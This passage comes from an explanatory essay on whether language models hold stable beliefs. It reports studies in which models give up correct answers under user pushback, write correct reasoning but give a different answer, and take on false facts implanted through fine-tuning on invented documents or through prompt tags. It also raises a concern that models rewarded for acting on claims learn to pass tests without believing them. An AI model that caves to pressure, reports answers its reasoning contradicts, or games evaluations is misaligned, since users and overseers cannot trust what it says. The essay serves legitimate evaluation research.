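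Consistent answers may not come from a stable state. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of twenty questions. The model secretly chose one of ten numbers, then answered another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which number it had chosen. GPT-4o's reported choice changed on 43% of turns, although a judge found no contradictions among its answers in the game.

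This result is weaker evidence against factual beliefs than it may seem. A model may have nowhere to keep an unwritten choice between turns, whereas it learned who composed *Boléro* during training. But the result still shows that consistent answers can have more than one cause.

Defenders of the average-case argument can keep premise 2 if they limit it to questions like those in the test set. They can then conclude that we can treat the model as believing p when ordinary users ask ordinary questions about p. This claim is useful, but it does not cover the refund customer. Before seeing the results, testers would also have to decide which circumstances are relevant.

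### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can identify stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they really think, but a model cannot receive the money and might not care about it. Researchers can, however, examine and alter a model's internal activity much more easily than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, and they propose four standards for calling it a belief:

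- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** the beliefs read from it roughly obey logic or the laws of probability, stay the same when the wording changes, and extend to combinations such as "p and q".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing answers, so altering it should change what the model writes.

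A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect a model to be perfectly coherent, because people aren't either. People are just coherent enough that it is useful to talk about their beliefs. One contradiction found by search would therefore count against the model having a belief without ruling it out.

A high consistency rate is not enough to show belief either. Many things besides truth are coherent, including what most people in Western countries believe. A model that tracked popular opinion could answer consistently under every wording and be wrong only where popular opinion is wrong. Andrews and Sarkar are similarly cautious about their betting measure, which they describe as a property of a model's responses that may or may not correspond to its "true" beliefs.

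A researcher could apply these standards to the Debussy answer by running a probe on the wording that caused it. If the representation still marked "Ravel composed *Boléro*" as true, the failure would lie somewhere between the representation and the answer. If the representation had changed too, the case against belief would be stronger. The probe would first have to meet the four standards itself, and there is some evidence that current probes do not. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work in which the internal direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative sentences. They think that if no representation meets the standards reasonably well, saying that models have beliefs would not be very useful.

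### Asking again and trying to persuade

Both arguments assume the model gets the same question in different words. In many tests, the user instead replies that the model's answer is wrong. That can give the model a reason to change its answer. A person who changes their mind for a good reason has not contradicted themselves, because they did not hold both views at once.

Bayes' rule shows how far an objection should move a believer:

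new odds that the answer is right = old odds × (chance of the objection if the answer is right ÷ chance of the objection if it is wrong)

A model that assigns 90% probability to an answer gives it odds of 9 to 1. If users object to wrong answers twice as often as to right ones, an objection should lower the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, and the model should keep its answer. If the objection comes from an expert who objects to wrong answers ten times as often, the odds fall to 0.9 to 1, or 47%, and a change of answer may be justified. If a script objects whether or not the answer is right, the odds should not change, but the model may be unable to tell the script from a user.

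If eight users independently object to an answer, and each is twice as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, their objections together would lower a confidence of 90% to about 3%. Eight objections from one user are much weaker evidence, because they are not independent of each other.

"Are you sure?" falls somewhere between asking again and persuading, because it contains no information about the subject but people often say it when they suspect a mistake. To test consistency without a follow-up that might persuade the model, a tester has to ask the reworded question in a new conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be during a conversation, and they point out that philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about how they should fit together at one time.

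### Eight rounds of pushback

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine models from 2025 that reason before answering. They used 700 multiple-choice questions and continued the conversation only where the model's first answer was correct. The user then made eight objections in random order, such as "Are you sure?", "Most people disagree with this" and "I think the answer should be" followed by a wrong option. The messages did not depend on the model's replies, so this is a fixed test set rather than a search.

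The table below shows average accuracy over the eight rounds of objections. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model switched to a wrong answer at least once.

| Model | First answers correct | Average accuracy under pushback | Switched at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 98.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 98.9% | 6% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 97.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 96.3% | 13% |
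| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 97.1% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 96.5% | 16% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 95.0% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 89.9% | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 86.3% | 52% |

Claude 4.5 had the best first answers, but it then changed 347 of them, more than half. Its average accuracy of 86.3% would look respectable to someone who did not know about these changes.

The follow-up rounds covered only questions that a model had already answered correctly, so accuracy under pushback and accuracy on first answers are shares of different sets of questions. Several models were more accurate under pushback than on their first answers. The researchers suggest that these models used the extra rounds to correct errors, but the questions in those rounds had no first-round errors to correct.

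If the models had been weighing evidence, messages that offered some should have caused more switches than messages that expressed only doubt or annoyance. Li and colleagues sorted the 1,108 switches by the kind of message that caused them. Some kinds include more messages than others, so the last column gives the number of switches per message:

| Kind of message | Messages | Switches | Switches per message |
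|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt or plain disagreement | 2 | 338 | 169 |
| Suggesting a wrong answer | 1 | 155 | 155 |
| Emotional or rude | 2 | 278 | 139 |
| Claiming expertise, a consensus or agreement | 3 | 337 | 112 |

The messages that claimed some kind of support caused the fewest switches each. This suggests that most of the switches were not reasonable responses to testimony. However, Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 account for more than half of the switches, and the pattern differs between models. Grok-4.1, for example, was unusually likely to accept a suggested wrong answer.

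It is also unclear whether a model that switches back believed the correct answer all along. Claude 4.5 returned to the correct answer and kept it on 175 of its 347 questions, but most of the messages object to whatever the model said last. Once a model has switched to a wrong answer, "Most people disagree with this" pushes it away from that answer too, so its return to the correct one may just be another concession. A model that never changed any answer would also get a perfect score, so testers would have to challenge wrong answers as well to find out whether a model changes its answers for good reasons.

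### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

In a later experiment, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, the same researchers (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared what a model wrote in its reasoning with the answer it gave. They again used eight rounds of pushback, mainly on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without separate reasoning. On the same 700 questions, Qwen3-32B switched to a wrong answer 12.0% of the time with reasoning and 30.1% without.

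With reasoning turned on, when the model first switched answers, its written reasoning still reached the correct option in 50.7% of cases, and in 50.0% on a second set of questions. In one example, the user asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsillar tissue is found. The model worked through the options again and concluded that the answer was C, then gave D as its final answer. Without separate reasoning, the text before the answer supported the correct option in only 13% to 15% of cases. A second language model checked the cases of correct reasoning with a wrong answer and agreed with the original classification in 86% of them.

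In about half of the cases, pushback changed the model's answer but not its reasoning. Someone who saw only the final answers would have concluded that the model's belief had changed every time. On a deep account of belief, the unchanged reasoning is evidence that the belief survived, but it is not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

Some of these switches may also be due to chance. Li and colleagues measured the probability the model gave each option just before it answered. When the model reasoned correctly but answered wrongly, the correct option had an average probability of 82%. They conclude that something later in the process overrides the correct option. But a model that samples from such a distribution will choose a wrong option about 18% of the time. Repeating the same conversation several times would show how many of the switches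 persist.

### Whether implanted facts survive challenge

In the pushback studies, nobody knows independently how firmly the model held its first answer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had more control, because they gave a model false beliefs themselves and then tested how deep these went. They used 24 false claims, from plausible news stories to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and implanted them one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They tried three methods:

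- **Prompting:** a system prompt, chosen as the most convincing of 20, told the model that the claim was true.
- **Model editing:** a program altered the parts of the network that stored the relevant facts.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning:** the model trained on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

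The first test was whether the model would use a claim without being asked about it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, one task was to write code for a smart oven. Prompting and fine-tuning both did well on such tasks, except with the most blatant falsehoods, and model editing did poorly.

The researchers then challenged the claims. One test told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it "actually" believed. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up their claims, while fine-tuned models kept most of theirs and sometimes argued that Claude was wrong. On ordinary tasks alone, prompting and fine-tuning would have looked about equally successful, so challenges can reveal differences that a high average hides.

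These challenges do not isolate belief, though. The first combined testimony with an instruction to ignore what the model had been taught. A model prompted to accept the claim therefore had two conflicting instructions, and may simply have followed the one in the challenge. The debate offered good arguments against false claims, so a reasonable believer should have been persuaded. Slocum and colleagues count resistance to such arguments as a sign of deep belief, which is fair if "deep" means firm, but a firm belief is not necessarily reasonable.

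The fine-tuned model is close to what Schwitzgebel calls an in-between case of belief. It used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A simple yes or no to whether the model believed the law would leave out half of this behaviour.

A standard probe of the models' internal activity classed most implanted claims as true, including claims implanted by prompting that the models had abandoned when challenged. A stricter probe distinguished most implanted claims from genuine facts but failed on the most plausible claims implanted by fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference may not mean disbelief, because the invented documents differ from ordinary text in other ways, such as how often they express surprise.

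Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the benefits of fine-tuning without training a new model for every claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each document's claim in a special tag in the prompt, so that the model would learn to accept whatever the tag contained. On simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that treated the claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. But when users pushed back, the model gave up these claims more readily than models fine-tuned on a single claim did.

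The researchers also rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The model's scores improved, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the scores also became harder to trust, since the model may have learned to pass the test without believing the claim more deeply. Similarly, if developers train a model on the contradictions that a search finds, finding none with the same search afterwards is weaker evidence about what the model believes.

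### Belief as a matter of degree

A position between the two arguments is that belief comes in degrees, and that the stronger the search a model's answers withstand, the more firmly the model believes p. On this view, a model that reverses its answer after two rewordings believes p weakly or not at all, while a model whose answer stays the same across thousands of targeted rewordings believes p about as firmly as we could reasonably expect.

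When rewordings are random, the average number of attempts needed to find a contradiction adds no information beyond the violation rate. If 2% of wordings produce a contradiction, a tester will need 50 attempts on average to find one, and if 40% do, the average is 2.5. A guided search can add information because it shows how quickly someone who adapts to the model's answers can find a contradiction.

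For pushback within a conversation, a similar scale already exists. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, borrowed survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. They analysed 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models and recorded when each model first abandoned a correct answer. If h(u) is the chance that a model gives way in round u after holding firm until then, the chance that it is still right after t rounds is

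S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

A model with a 2% chance of abandoning its answer in each round has an 85% chance of keeping it through all eight. A model with a 10% chance of abandoning it in the first round and a 1% chance in each later round has an 84% chance of keeping it. These overall chances are almost the same, but the second model is much less likely to abandon an answer that it has kept after the first objection.

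The main objection to the graded position is that any required level of robustness is arbitrary. Nothing about belief makes 270 the right number of rewordings to withstand, rather than 10 or a million. If the set of possible wordings is open-ended, a strong enough search might find a contradiction for every claim, perhaps including every claim that a person believes.

Defenders can reply that many useful words have no sharp boundary. People disagree about how tall someone must be to count as tall, but they can still compare heights. The required strength can also depend on the purpose of the claim. A model that helps students revise needs to withstand ordinary questions, while a model that approves insurance claims will face people who profit from its mistakes. The problem with this second reply is that the same model could then believe p in the classroom but not at the insurance company,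 although nothing inside it has changed.

The comparison with height fails for a different reason, which is that searches, unlike heights, have no single order. In Sharma and colleagues' tests on general reference texts, MiniMax M2.1 withstood PAIR better than GPT-5-chat did, but SECA much worse. Dragonevskiy's bounded traders avoid this problem because their levels are nested, but real search methods are not. A tester can therefore say that a model's answers withstood a particular search, but not that they withstood all searches of a certain strength.

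High resistance also has more than one explanation. A model that repeated the same answer whatever anyone asked or argued would be at the top of the scale. The graded position therefore measures how stable an answer is. A claim that the model believes the answer needs further evidence that it uses the answer elsewhere, as in the smart-oven task, and gives it up when presented with good reasons to.

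### Equal rates with different patterns of failure

Two models can have the same violation rate but need different descriptions of what they believe. In the earlier example of 100 facts with 20 wordings each, both models contradicted their usual answers 2% of the time. One model's contradictions were spread across 40 facts, and the other's all fell on five. Suppose those five facts are all about the lengths of rivers.

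Under the worst-case argument, the scattered model lacks 40 beliefs and the river model lacks only five, and more rewordings would widen the gap. Under the average-case argument, the two models are equal. Neither result fits the models' behavior very well. On each of its 40 facts, the scattered model gives its usual answer under 19 of the 20 wordings, which looks like a belief with an occasional slip. On its five facts, the river model gives its usual answer only 60% of the time, and it is doubtful that it believes anything definite about them.

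The same contradiction is therefore stronger evidence against belief for the river model than for the scattered model. If the scattered model's slips are independent, then after one slip about a fact, the next random wording still has a 2% chance of producing another. In the river model, after one contradiction about a fact, that chance is about 40%.

A tester can use this difference to interpret a contradiction by writing 20 new rewordings of the question, without looking at the model's answers, and asking each in a separate conversation. If at most one of the 20 answers contradicts the usual answer, the search has probably found an isolated slip. If about eight do, the search has found a fact on which the model has no settled answer. Twenty questions about related facts, such as the lengths of other rivers, would then show whether the problem affects one fact or the whole topic.

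The pattern also matters to users. Someone who knows about the river model's weakness can look up river lengths elsewhere and trust its other answers. A user of the scattered model can't tell which answers to check, so one who needs to be certain has to check them all, although each is very likely to be right. Dragonevskiy's results for Qwen2.5-7B, which was coherent about capital cities but not about river lengths, suggest that the river model is plausible. It is more accurate to say that such a model has stable answers about capitals but not about river lengths than to say that it believes most geographical facts.
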